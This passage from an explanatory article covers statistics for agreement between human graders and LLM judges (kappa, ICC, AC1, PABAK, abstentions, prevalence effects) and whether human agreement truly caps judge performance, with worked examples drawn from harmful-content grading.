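Pearson's correlation is a poor substitute for the ICC because it ignores constant differences between graders. If one grader gives eight responses the ratings 1, 2, 3 and 4, twice each, and a second grader rates every response one point higher, their correlation is 1, although they never give the same response the same rating. The ICC is 0.74 because its formula counts the variance between graders. A "consistency" version of the ICC leaves this variance out and would be 1 here. James lists six versions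 of the ICC in common use, so a report needs to name the one it used.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the ICC to test whether a scale's range affects agreement between people and models. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human rating and the average model rating was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. On the 25 items from ToxiGen, a benchmark for detecting hate speech, it was 0.862, 0.832 and 0.834. With so few items, differences that small could easily be chance.

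On the 0–5 scale, the average of the twelve students' ratings had a reliability of 0.957, which corresponds to about 0.65 for a single student. The 0.853 also compares two averages. Single models scored lower against the human average, from 0.816 for GPT-4o down to 0.596 for a small Mistral model.

The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. On the 0–5 scale, the typical gap between the average model rating and the average human rating was smaller for summaries of news articles (10% of the scale) than for ToxiGen (13%), yet the ICC for the summaries was only 0.582. Li and colleagues explain that a judge can have a small average gap and still fail to track which items people rate higher. When people's ratings are all fairly similar, a judge can stay close to them without telling good items from bad. It therefore helps to report the average gap next to the ICC.

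### Five names for one number

Researchers who test judges often report correlation coefficients alongside kappa. On binary labels, several of these coefficients are equal. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists five: Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. For A and B, each of them is 0.663, so reporting all five gives no more evidence of agreement than reporting one.

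Phi and the Matthews coefficient are Pearson's r for data with two values. Spearman's rho, which is Pearson's r computed on ranks, gives the same result on such data. All the harmless items share one rank and all the harmful items share another, and replacing 0 and 1 with two other numbers in the same order doesn't change Pearson's r.

Kendall's tau-b compares the graders' flags across pairs of responses. A pair supports agreement if both graders flagged the same one of the two responses and neither flagged the other. There are 120 × 780 = 93,600 such pairs. In another 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs, A flagged only one response and B flagged only the other. The difference is 92,000. Tau-b divides this by the geometric mean of the number of pairs in which A flagged exactly one response (200 × 800) and the number in which B did (140 × 860). The result is 92,000 / 138,795, or 0.663. The formula for phi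 has the same terms, so it gives the same value.

Cohen's kappa can be written as a fraction with the same numerator as phi, 92,000. The denominators are different averages of 200 × 860 = 172,000 and 140 × 800 = 112,000. Phi uses their geometric mean, 138,795, and kappa uses their ordinary average, 142,000, which gives a kappa of 0.648. An ordinary average is never smaller than a geometric mean, so kappa is never further from zero than phi. Kappa and phi are equal when the graders have the same flag rate or when both statistics are zero.

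Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend kappa as the one coefficient that adds something to phi, because the gap between the two measures how far the judge's flag rate has drifted from the human's. The gap does reflect this drift, but it is not very sensitive. B flags 30% fewer responses than A, yet the gap is only 0.015. The gap also shrinks as the association weakens, and it is zero when there is no association, whatever the flag rates are. Reporting the flag rates themselves, 20% and 14%, shows the drift more clearly.

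Kappa penalizes a difference in flag rates more than phi does and less than pi does. In the earlier example, where A flagged 400 responses and B flagged 100 of those, phi is 0.41, kappa is 0.29 and pi is 0.20.

Like raw agreement, none of these coefficients shows which grader flags more. Swapping the number of responses that only A flagged (80) with the number that only B flagged (20) would leave S, kappa, pi, alpha, AC1, phi and F1 unchanged. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing all four cells of the table. Publishing them also lets readers compute any coefficient they prefer.

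For panels of judges with binary labels, alpha equals Fleiss' kappa plus (1 − Fleiss' kappa) divided by the total number of labels. With three judges, 100 items and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, the difference is 0.0013, so there is no point in reporting both.

It is less clear how often researchers report redundant coefficients. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on language model judges and classed 11 as mainly about graded scores, 7 as about choices between two answers, only 3 as about binary labels, 2 as about panels of judges and 1 as covering several kinds of label. The papers that reported several correlations together generally did so for graded scores, where the coefficients differ. The survey gives stronger support to another complaint, that some papers discarded ties, refusals and invalid outputs while others counted them as one of the valid labels, and almost none presented this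 as a deliberate choice.

### When a judge abstains

Evaluators often let a judge answer "cannot assess" when it lacks the information to decide. They then have to do something with those answers before they can compute agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch distinguish three options: drop the item, count the abstention as a negative label, or keep it as a third label. They apply all three to 100 invented judgments about whether a response meets a criterion. If the criterion is "contains harmful content", the table is:

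| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Human: harmful** | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| **Human: harmless** | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| **Human: cannot assess** | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A cautious safety evaluator might count abstentions as harmful, so the next table also includes that option.

| Treatment of abstentions | Items | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa | Judge's flag rate |
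|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drop the item | 70 | 71% | 0.417 | 57% |
| Count as harmless | 100 | 70% | 0.394 | 45% |
| Count as harmful | 100 | 70% | 0.341 | 65% |
| Keep as a third label | 100 | 60% | 0.370 | 45% |

Kappa changes modestly, but the flag rate ranges from 45% to 65%. A reader who saw only the final rate of harmful responses would not know that a fifth of the judge's answers were abstentions.

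Dropping items with abstentions measures how well the judge does when both it and the human give a definite label. The result holds for the full set only if abstentions are unrelated to difficulty, which seems unlikely, since difficulty is a natural reason to abstain. A judge could even raise its kappa by abstaining on every borderline case, so a kappa of 0.7 with 40% abstentions is not comparable to a kappa of 0.7 with 5%. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore ask evaluators to report coverage, the share of items that received a definite label, together with agreement on those items.

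Counting abstentions as harmless treats "I can't tell" and "this is fine" as the same answer. Keeping "cannot assess" as a third label preserves the distinction, but the evaluator then has to decide how serious each kind of disagreement is. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between "harmful" and "cannot assess" as seriously as one between "harmful" and "harmless". Weighted kappa can penalize the first less, if the evaluator sets a distance between an abstention and each of the other labels. The correlations are also no longer interchangeable with three values, because their results depend on the number assigned to an abstention.

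### Which coefficient answers which question

A test of a judge usually compares the human graders with each other and the judge with the humans. The human graders are meant to be interchangeable, so a coefficient that pools their labels, such as alpha, makes sense for the first comparison. The judge and the humans have different roles, so kappa fits the second comparison better, as long as the evaluator reports both flag rates with it. But kappa and alpha estimate chance agreement differently, so an evaluator who wants to use human agreement as a ceiling for the judge should compute the same coefficient for both comparisons.

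| Question | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Do interchangeable graders label alike, including how often they flag? | Scott's pi for two graders, Fleiss' kappa for more, Krippendorff's alpha if labels are missing |
| Do a particular judge and a particular human agree more than their flag rates alone would produce? | Cohen's kappa |
| How strongly do two sets of binary labels go together? | Phi |
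| How far are two graders above coin-tossing? | Bennett's S |
| How reliable are graders who guess when unsure and are otherwise right? | Gwet's AC1 |
| How close are ratings on an ordered harm scale? | Weighted kappa, or alpha with a stated distance function |
| How reliable is one numerical rating, or the average of a panel? | The ICC for a single grader or for the mean |
| Does the judge flag too much or too little? | The four cells of the table, with one grader as the reference |

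## Why high agreement can give a low kappa

Kappa depends on how common harm is among the graded responses as well as on how good the graders are. Suppose two graders each have a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. Both flag a harmful response with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree on 82% of harmful responses. They also agree on 82% of harmless responses, because both correctly pass one with probability 0.81 and both wrongly flag it with probability 0.01. Their overall agreement is therefore 82% however common harm is.

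Expected agreement does change with the share of responses that are harmful. If that share is *p*, each grader flags 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) of all responses, or 0.1 + 0.8*p*. As harm gets rarer, both graders pass more responses, and two graders who pass nearly everything would often match by chance.

| Prevalence | Each grader's flag rate | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
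| 50% | 50% | 82% | 50.0% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 18% | 82% | 70.5% | 0.39 |
| 1% | 10.8% | 82% | 80.7% | 0.07 |

For two graders with the same error rates and independent errors, the general formula is

**kappa = *J*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)]**

where *q* is the flag rate and *J* is Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. *J* is 0.8 in every row. The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much the responses really differ in harmfulness, and it falls from 0.25 to about 0.01 down the table. The term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how much the labels vary, and it only falls to about 0.10, because false alarms keep coming. Scott's pi, phi and alpha would be practically the same here, because the flag rates are equal.

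The kappa of 0.07 reflects how little the two graders' flags overlap. Of 1,000 responses at 1% prevalence, ten are harmful. Each grader flags about 108 responses, nine harmful and 99 harmless, but the two flag the same response only about 18 times. So when one grader flags a response, the other flags it too 17% of the time, not much more than the 11% for a response picked at random.

Safety tests tend to fall near the bottom of this table. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that lopsided labels are common in safety evaluation, for instance when judges asked whether a response is a refusal almost always answer "no", so they report raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. If 5% of responses were harmful, roughly the share that failed in Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1, the two graders above would have a kappa of 0.25.

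Comparing kappas from different validation sets can also be misleading, because the mix of responses may differ. The curriculum-learning study described earlier checked its judge on 100 responses that the judge had labeled unsafe and 100 that it had labeled safe. The judge agreed with humans on 93% of them, which gives a kappa of 0.86. In the study of agents with memory, agreement was slightly higher, at 95%, but because about nine in ten responses were safe, the kappa comes to only 0.78.

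### Is it a paradox?

Feinstein and Cicchetti named this effect in 1990, in a pair of articles on "high agreement but low kappa". They described two paradoxes, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* traces to the balance and symmetry of the table's totals. The first is the effect of prevalence just derived. The second is that, at the same observed agreement, kappa can be higher when the graders' flag rates differ than when they match. In the earlier example, where one grader flags 400 responses and the other flags only 100 of those, kappa is 0.29. If each grader flagged 250 and they still agreed on 70%, kappa would be 0.20.

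The second effect is hard to defend, and Scott's pi avoids it. The prevalence effect is easier to defend. Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that researchers have exaggerated kappa's problems, and that any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence as well as on agreement. Two raters who each say "positive" 90% of the time, independently of each other, will agree on 82% of cases. Even if they disagreed as often as those rates allow, they would still agree on 80%. So 82% agreement is decent evidence of reliability when labels are balanced, but no evidence when nine in ten are the same.

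The same reasoning supports alpha. If ten of 1,000 responses are harmful, the sample gives only ten chances to see whether graders recognise harm, however reliably they pass the other 990.

Kappa describes graders on a particular set of items, so a low value despite high agreement is informative. It would be a paradox only if kappa were supposed to describe the graders alone. The pair above have a low kappa at 1% prevalence because their 10% false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than there are real cases. If they cut that rate to 1% and still caught 90% of the harm, they would agree on 97.9% of responses and kappa would rise to 0.42, with harm just as rare. This also means that nobody can take a low kappa as proof of careless grading without knowing the prevalence.

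### Two remedies and what they reward

Prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) removes the effect by setting the two agreement cells of the table to their average and the two disagreement cells to theirs, then computing kappa on the result. Both graders' flag rates become 50%, so expected agreement is 50% and PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus 1. With two labels, PABAK is identical to Bennett's S. The two graders in the derivation get a PABAK of 0.64 at every prevalence.

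For the same graders, Gwet's AC1 rises as harm gets rarer, from 0.64 at 50% prevalence to 0.74 at 10% and 0.78 at 1%.

The adjustments can be large. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* compared two sources of automatic reminders about patient care. For a reminder that a patient had contraindications to an anti-platelet drug, kappa was 0.10 and PABAK was 0.85. The published figures imply that both sources issued this reminder in only about 1% of cases, so nearly all of the 0.85 came from cases in which neither issued it. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of how reliably people rate street features from images, warns that PABAK ignores differences in prevalence and assumes that neither rater uses a label more than the other. It recommends reporting PABAK with kappa.

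Both remedies give high scores to graders who almost always say "safe", whether or not they have read anything:

| Pair of graders | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B from the running table | 90% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| B and C, where C labels everything harmless | 86% | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Two graders who each flag a random 1% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
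| Two graders who each flag 10%, never the same response | 80% | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

AC1 gives B nearly the same score with A, who read the responses, as with C, who didn't. It gives the two random graders the highest score in the table. In the last row, which is Vach and Gerke's example with the labels swapped, the graders disagree as much as their flag rates allow, but AC1 is still 0.76.

Vach and Gerke trace this behaviour to the formula. AC1 subtracts the probability that two independent graders with the same flag rate would *disagree*, so it subtracts least where chance matches are most common. They also reject the argument that AC1 is less biased. Gwet's proof measures every coefficient against a true value that comes from AC1's own model of guessing, so AC1 comes closest to it, as expected.

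AC1 has nevertheless become popular. Vach and Gerke count 3 citations of Gwet's 2008 paper in 2010 and 160 in 2021. They attribute part of the increase to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which compared the two coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients. By 2023, some researchers were criticising others for still using kappa. Vach and Gerke accept that AC1 could be used as a separate measure with its own scale of verbal labels. An evaluator who has independent evidence that the graders read every response and can recognise harm has some reason to use AC1, but AC1 can't supply that evidence.

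### Unequal flag rates and the highest possible kappa

Kappa can reach 1 only if both graders flag the same number of items. In the running table, A flags 200 responses and B flags 140, so at least 60 responses must get different labels. Agreement therefore can't exceed 94%, and kappa can't exceed (0.94 − 0.716) / 0.284, or 0.789. Agreement also can't fall below 66%, because A passes 800 responses and B passes 860, so at least 660 responses must be passed by both. At 66% agreement, kappa would be −0.20.

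Safak (2020), in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score*, proposes rescaling agreement by these limits. The score is 0 when agreement is what chance predicts, 1 when it is the highest that the flag rates allow, and −1 when it is the lowest. Above chance, the formula is

**score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (highest possible agreement − expected agreement)**

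For A and B this is 0.184 / 0.224, or 0.82, which is also their kappa of 0.648 divided by its maximum of 0.789. In the general rescaling formula, the floor is still chance agreement, as in kappa, but the ceiling drops from 100% to 94%.

Lowering the ceiling stops part of the disagreement from reducing the score. In Safak's example, restated in terms of harm, one grader flags 10% of responses and another flags 90%, including all of the first grader's. They agree on only 20% of the responses but score a perfect 1. Another pair, who each flag half of the responses and agree on 40%, score −0.2. Safak reads the score as "intent-to-agree" and says that differences in the raters' biases stop the first pair from agreeing more often. But the flag rates are totals of labels that the graders chose, and a developer would report a harmful-response rate of 10% or 90%, depending on which grader they used.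 Cohen considered this point in his 1960 paper, which Safak quotes, and concluded that disagreement forced by the totals is still disagreement.

The score can help explain a low kappa. If it is close to 1 while kappa is low, the grader who flagged more items as harmful also flagged nearly everything the other grader did, as happens when one grader is stricter. The score shouldn't replace kappa as a measure of whether two graders are interchangeable.

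### What low kappas have meant in practice

A low kappa can reflect real disagreement even when AC1 is high. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) used two automatic scorers to mark models' answers and had three people check a sample against the reference answers. On 100 shared outputs, the first and second raters agreed on 84.0%, with a kappa of 0.38 and an AC1 of 0.82. The first and third agreed on 97.0%, with a kappa of 0.90 and an AC1 of 0.96.

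One might put the 0.38 down to lopsided labels, but the second rater really was grading differently. Among outputs that both automatic scorers had marked wrong, the second rater accepted 12 of 27 as correct. The first accepted 1 of 23 and the third none of 26. Where the first two raters disagreed, the third sided with the first 14 times out of 16. (AC1 also got some help from a rarely used extra verdict. With only two labels available, the same figures would have given about 0.78.)

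*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast among three small language models judging medical answers. One question was whether an answer advised the patient to seek lab tests or a specialist, and almost none did.

| Judges | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama and Olmo | 97.58% | 0.000 |
| Llama and Qwen | 96.22% | 0.000 |
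| Olmo and Qwen | 96.24% | 0.375 |

PABAK would be 0.92 for both of the last two pairs, but only Olmo and Qwen agreed more than chance predicts about *which* answers gave the advice. On whether an answer suggested managing symptoms at home, the same two judges agreed less often (79% of answers) but had a higher kappa (0.48).

In other cases the sample can't show whether the graders are good. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, kappa was 0.000 on some subsets where one annotator had given every item the same label. The paper attributes this to the prevalence paradox and relies instead on high raw agreement and AC1, but the high AC1 doesn't show that the annotators were good. The zero doesn't show that they were poor either, because kappa is always 0 when exactly one of two graders gives every item the same label, however good the other is.

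In four collections of prompts in *Code as a Weapon* (2026), the judges' consensus was that all but 2 of the 2,948 prompts asked for code. Average agreement ranged from 85.0% to 98.9%, and the paper treats kappa as uninformative there, which seems correct. But with so few prompts that didn't ask for code, the agreement figures can't show whether the judges would recognise one.

Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Exposía*, prefer raw agreement when most scores are the same. Pairs of instructors graded students' research proposals and peer reviews on dozens of criteria, and on some criteria over 90% of the scores were the same. Agreement with partial credit for near misses averaged 0.89 on the reviews and 0.79 on the proposals, while alpha averaged 0.13 and 0.20. Raw agreement is a fair guide to how often a student's mark would change with a different instructor. It is a much weaker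 guide to whether two instructors would pick out the same weak reviews, which is closer to what a safety evaluator needs to know about harmful responses.

### Do the verbal labels survive?

Besides Landis and Koch's scale for putting kappa into words, *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, describes scales by Fleiss and by Altman. Here is how all three describe the two graders from the derivation, whose error rates never change:

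| Prevalence | Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | Substantial | Good | Intermediate to good |
| 10% | 0.39 | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| 1% | 0.07 | Slight | Poor | Poor |

The label can change from "substantial" to "slight" while the graders stay the same, so it can't be a judgment of the graders. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were subjective. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York teaching page, prefers Altman's wording because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true, but it also points out that kappa depends on prevalence, which a change of wording doesn't fix.

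Fixed kappa thresholds have the same defect. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) compares three safety judges on 200 items per scenario and flags a scenario as "judge-divergent" if their average pairwise kappa is below 0.6. The two graders above would reach 0.6 only if between 30% and 70% of items were harmful. If 10% were harmful, they would have to cut both error rates from 10% to about 5% to reach it, and if 1% were harmful, to about 0.6%. The paper also cautions that agreement can't determine which labels are correct.

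Terms such as "substantial" and "moderate" are less misleading when the judges being compared graded the same items. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus was "substantial" for Gemini (0.75) and Qwen (0.68) and "moderate" for Kimi (0.56). Prevalence was the same for all three, so it can't explain that ranking. The paper used kappa instead of F1 on the grounds that kappa handles imbalanced labels well, which is only partly true. Its kappas for separate criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, and some of that spread could come from differences in how often each criterion applied.

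Summaries across studies are even harder to interpret. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and concluded that alignment was often "moderate to strong" where researchers had checked judges against human experts, but varied substantially between tasks. The measures it collected included percent agreement, kappa and correlations. Without the underlying tables, a reader can't tell how much of the variation came from the judges and how much from the choice of measure and the mix of labels.

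### What to report

The four cells of the table are still the most useful results to publish. For a quick summary, separate agreement figures for each label are better than one overall figure. Agreement on "harmful" is twice the number of items that both graders flag, divided by the total number of flags they gave. Agreement on "harmless" is calculated the same way from the items they pass.

| Pair of graders | Agreement on "harmful" | Agreement on "harmless" |
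|---|---:|---:|
| A and B | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| B and C | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| 90%/10% graders, 50% prevalence | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 90%/10% graders, 10% prevalence | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 90%/10% graders, 1% prevalence | 0.17 | 0.90 |

Grader C's problem is obvious from the zero. These figures still depend on prevalence, as the last three rows show, so evaluators should also say how they drew the sample and whether they added harmful items. True-positive and false-positive rates don't depend on prevalence, but calculating them requires labels that the evaluator can treat as the truth.

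Each figure also needs a confidence interval. According to the handbook chapter, a coefficient of 0.50, "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, isn't statistically distinguishable from 0 with two raters, two labels and ten items. For A and B, the 95% interval for kappa is about 0.59 to 0.71 on 1,000 responses. On 200 responses with the same proportions, it would be about 0.51 to 0.79, or from "moderate" nearly to the top of "substantial".

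This problem is worse when harm is rare. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 200 responses contains two harmful ones on average, and about 13% of such samples contain none. No coefficient can make up for having so few harmful responses, so the evaluator has to grade more responses or deliberately include more that are likely to be harmful.

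## Is agreement among graders really a ceiling?

Many researchers have treated agreement among human graders as the highest score a machine can reach. They claim that no system can agree with a grader more than graders agree with one another. On this view, if two people gave the same label to 82% of responses, a machine judge's average agreement with them could be at most 82%.

Agreement among graders is not a ceiling, though prominent researchers have claimed it is. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers that make the claim, none of which cites a source. They looked for one and hired a literature search service, but found nothing. Two of the six make a narrower claim, that human agreement limits how well anyone can *measure* a system's performance. This is closer to the truth, because errors in the labels do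 lower a perfect system's score, but not as far as the level of human agreement.

In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) took as their main hypothesis that agreement among human graders limits how well a classifier can perform. They trained classifiers on 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages, which people had labelled negative, neutral or positive. The Polish classifier levelled off at an alpha of 0.536, just below the human agreement of 0.571, which seemed to support the hypothesis. But the Bulgarian classifier reached 0.378 against the humans' 0.367, and the German one also beat the human figure. Mozetič and colleagues blamed poor annotation and advised against using human agreement as a guide when alpha is below 0.4, but this excludes the cases in which a classifier can most easily beat human agreement.

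Believing that agreement among graders is a ceiling can lead researchers to pay for new human ratings. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, give the example of SimLex-999, a test of word similarity. Its creators collected new ratings partly because systems had already reached human agreement on older tests, and they took this to mean that those tests had no room left for improvement.

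### How a judge can beat human agreement

The two graders in the earlier example each label 90% of responses correctly, with independent errors, and so agree on 82%. A perfect judge agrees with either grader whenever that grader is right, which is 90% of the time. If half of the responses are harmful, the floor is 50%. With human agreement as the ceiling, the perfect judge's rescaled score is (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.82 − 0.50), or 1.25.

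Two graders agree with each other less than a perfect judge agrees with one of them, because both graders make errors and the perfect judge makes none.

A judge needn't be perfect to score above 1. If each grader is right with probability *a* and the judge with probability *b*, all with independent errors, the judge agrees with a grader on *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of the items. With the same floor and ceiling, its rescaled score simplifies to

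**rescaled score = (2*b* − 1) / (2*a* − 1)**

A judge that is right 90% of the time, like the graders, scores 1. One that is right 95% of the time scores 1.125. Under these assumptions, a score of 1 means the judge is as accurate as a typical grader, and a more accurate judge can score higher.

Pooling labels raises the judge's score further. With three such graders, all three are right on 72.9% of responses and exactly two are right on 24.3%, so the majority is right on 97.2%. A perfect judge therefore agrees with the pooled label that often, although any two of the graders agree on only 82% of responses.

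In practice nobody knows how accurate the graders are, but their agreement limits how accurate they can be. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, start from the fact that two graders must agree whenever both are right. If one grader's being right on an item doesn't make the other less likely to be right, both are right at least *a*² of the time. So *a*² can't exceed their agreement, and two equally accurate graders who agree on 82% of items are right at most 90.6% of the time. (For three graders who may differ in accuracy, the bound is a looser 93.8%.)

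Xu and colleagues also show when a judge's agreement with the pooled label is a lower bound on its accuracy. With two labels, the judge must be right at least half of the time when the pooled label is wrong. A judge that met this condition and matched the majority on 97.2% of items would be at least 97.2% accurate, and so better than the average grader. Using this method, they found that some models for classifying sentiment and for judging whether one sentence follows from another were very likely already better than the average annotator. But this condition is demanding for a model trained on human labels, because the model may have learned the humans' mistakes.

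### Systems that have done it

Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored above human agreement. The median system scored 0.836, and the median human agreement was 0.75. In the task of detecting lies in trial testimony, for example, humans barely agreed beyond chance, and a simple classifier did much better.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the derivation, because most of them compare a system's F1 with a human agreement score. F1 and kappa are nearly equal when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark phrases in a long text, but they differ when graders sort items into two classes. In the running table, B's F1 with A as the reference is 0.71, while the kappa between A and B is 0.65, so a judge that copied B's labels exactly would seem to beat the agreement between A and B by 0.06.

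Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the 20 results aren't noise, because the systems' scores rise with human agreement (a rank correlation of 0.81). But the same pattern would appear if the systems' true performance exactly equaled human agreement and their scores beat it by luck.

More recent studies use the same statistic for both comparisons. In *PsychAgent* (2026), two people and a language model rated AI counsellors. The two people gave the same rating 74.2% of the time, while the model matched one of them 78.7% of the time and the other 90.3%. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a judge scored 168 images. Weighted kappa averaged 0.53 between pairs of humans and ranged from 0.53 to 0.58 between the judge and each human.

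The same judge's kappa against the humans' majority label was 0.73, higher than that of any human pair. Most of that increase comes from the majority label being less noisy than one person's label. A fairer comparison is the matched human baseline, which scores each human against the others in the same way. The judge's correlation with the average of the four humans was 0.70, while each human's correlation with the average of the other three was 0.59 to 0.66.

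### When a model does fall short

Richie and colleagues used simulations to find out when a model agrees with human graders more than the graders agree with each other. In their first experiment, each item had a number, and two simulated graders followed the same partly random rule, which made them more likely to label an item positive if its number was higher. A simple model learned from 1,000 items, half labelled by each grader, and then labelled 100 new ones. Over 100 repetitions, its kappa with the graders averaged about 0.35, while the graders' kappa with each other averaged 0.16.

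A model can agree with graders more often than they agree with each other. If two graders each independently have a 70% chance of flagging an item, they agree on it 58% of the time (49% both flag it, 9% neither does). A model that always gives the likelier label agrees with either grader 70% of the time. Since the two simulated graders were identical, they could equally be one person labelling everything twice, so a grader's consistency with themselves isn't a ceiling either.

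The second experiment made the task less favourable to the model in four ways:

- One grader was more inclined to label items positive than the other.
- The graders became more consistent, which raised their agreement.
- The graders also used a second number that the model could not see.
- The model's own answers became partly random.

Richie and colleagues ran 54 combinations of these settings, and the model scored higher than the graders' agreement in 46. In all eight exceptions the graders used the hidden number, and in seven of them the model's answers were also partly random. The model still scored higher in the setting the researchers considered realistic, where the graders had a kappa of 0.61, differed slightly in strictness and used a little information that the model lacked.

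Differences in strictness widened the model's lead. They lowered the agreement between the two graders, while the model learned a threshold between theirs and so stayed fairly close to both. That result may not apply to a language model judge that works from a written rubric, because such a judge hasn't learned from the graders' labels and may be stricter or more lenient than all of them. The result about missing information is easier to apply. A judge that sees only a response may well fall short of human agreement if the human graders saw the whole conversation.

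### The limit that noisy ratings do set

Errors in human ratings limit how well a judge can score, and for correlations the limit is simple. Suppose each rating is the item's true value plus a random error, and the errors are unrelated to the true values and to one another. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from the true values. If two graders' errors are equally large, the correlation between their ratings equals this reliability.

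A perfect judge reports the true values. Its covariance with the ratings is the variance of the true values, since the errors contribute nothing. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

**highest possible correlation = √(true variance / rating variance) = √reliability**

If two graders correlate at 0.49, a perfect judge correlates with either of them at 0.70, the square root of 0.49. The old claim that agreement among graders is a ceiling omits the square root. By the same rule, the two graders who were each right 90% of the time correlate at 0.64 on balanced labels, and a perfect judge correlates with either of them at 0.80.

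For the Polish tweets, taking the square root of the human agreement of 0.571 would put the limit at roughly 0.76, so the classifier that stopped improving at 0.536 was probably limited by its method rather than by the labels. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives ceilings of this kind for weighted kappa in essay scoring and shows that agreement between two humans can underestimate the true ceiling.

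The limit rises when each item has more ratings, because averaging *k* ratings divides the error variance by *k*. If one rating has reliability *r*, then

**reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)**

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a system that predicts how safe a street feels. In 70 sessions, participants gave 3,669 ratings of 494 street images on a scale from 1 to 5. Two people who saw the same image differed by 1.17 points on average, and the reliability of a single rating was only 0.138.

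| Ratings per image | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 7.4 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The study averaged 7.4 ratings per image, and the published ceiling is 0.737. (The paper also gives a reliability of 0.525, which implies a ceiling of 0.725, but the difference hardly matters here.) The system's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.262. Dividing 0.262 by the ceiling gives 0.36, an estimate of how well the predictions would correlate with the average of an unlimited number of ratings.

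Using human agreement as the ceiling would have made the system look much better. The system correlated with individual ratings at 0.125, and two individual ratings of the same image correlated at about 0.138, so the system would have appeared to reach 91% of the ceiling. The correct limit on correlation with a single rating is 0.37, and the system reached about a third of that.

Parkinson and colleagues then tried a second version, which had scored 44% higher on their development benchmark. It reached only 0.250 on the field ratings. They suggest that some constraint outside the two models limited both. Noise in the ratings can't be the main constraint, because it would have allowed a correlation of about 0.74.

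With enough raters, the limit can be far above what any single person achieves. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) uses about 80 ratings for each of 130 recordings of second-language English speakers. Two raters' fluency scores correlated at 0.39 on average, and one rater's scores correlated with the consensus at 0.62. The automated system's correlation with the consensus was 0.82, higher than that of 81% of individual raters, but the limit was 0.99. The "ceiling" in the title is the 0.62, which is only the typical result for one rater, and the best raters also exceeded it.

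Adding raters brings diminishing returns. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent meaning, eight ratings per item had a reliability of 0.72 to 0.84, which limits the correlation to between 0.85 and 0.92. Raising the reliability to 0.90 would have raised that limit only to 0.95, and would have required about 14 raters for items shown out of context and 25 to 29 for items in context.

### When some items are noisier than others

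The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that every item has the same number of ratings and that the ratings are equally noisy across items. The street images had from 5 to about 65 ratings each. Graders of harmful content probably also agree closely on some responses and disagree on others.

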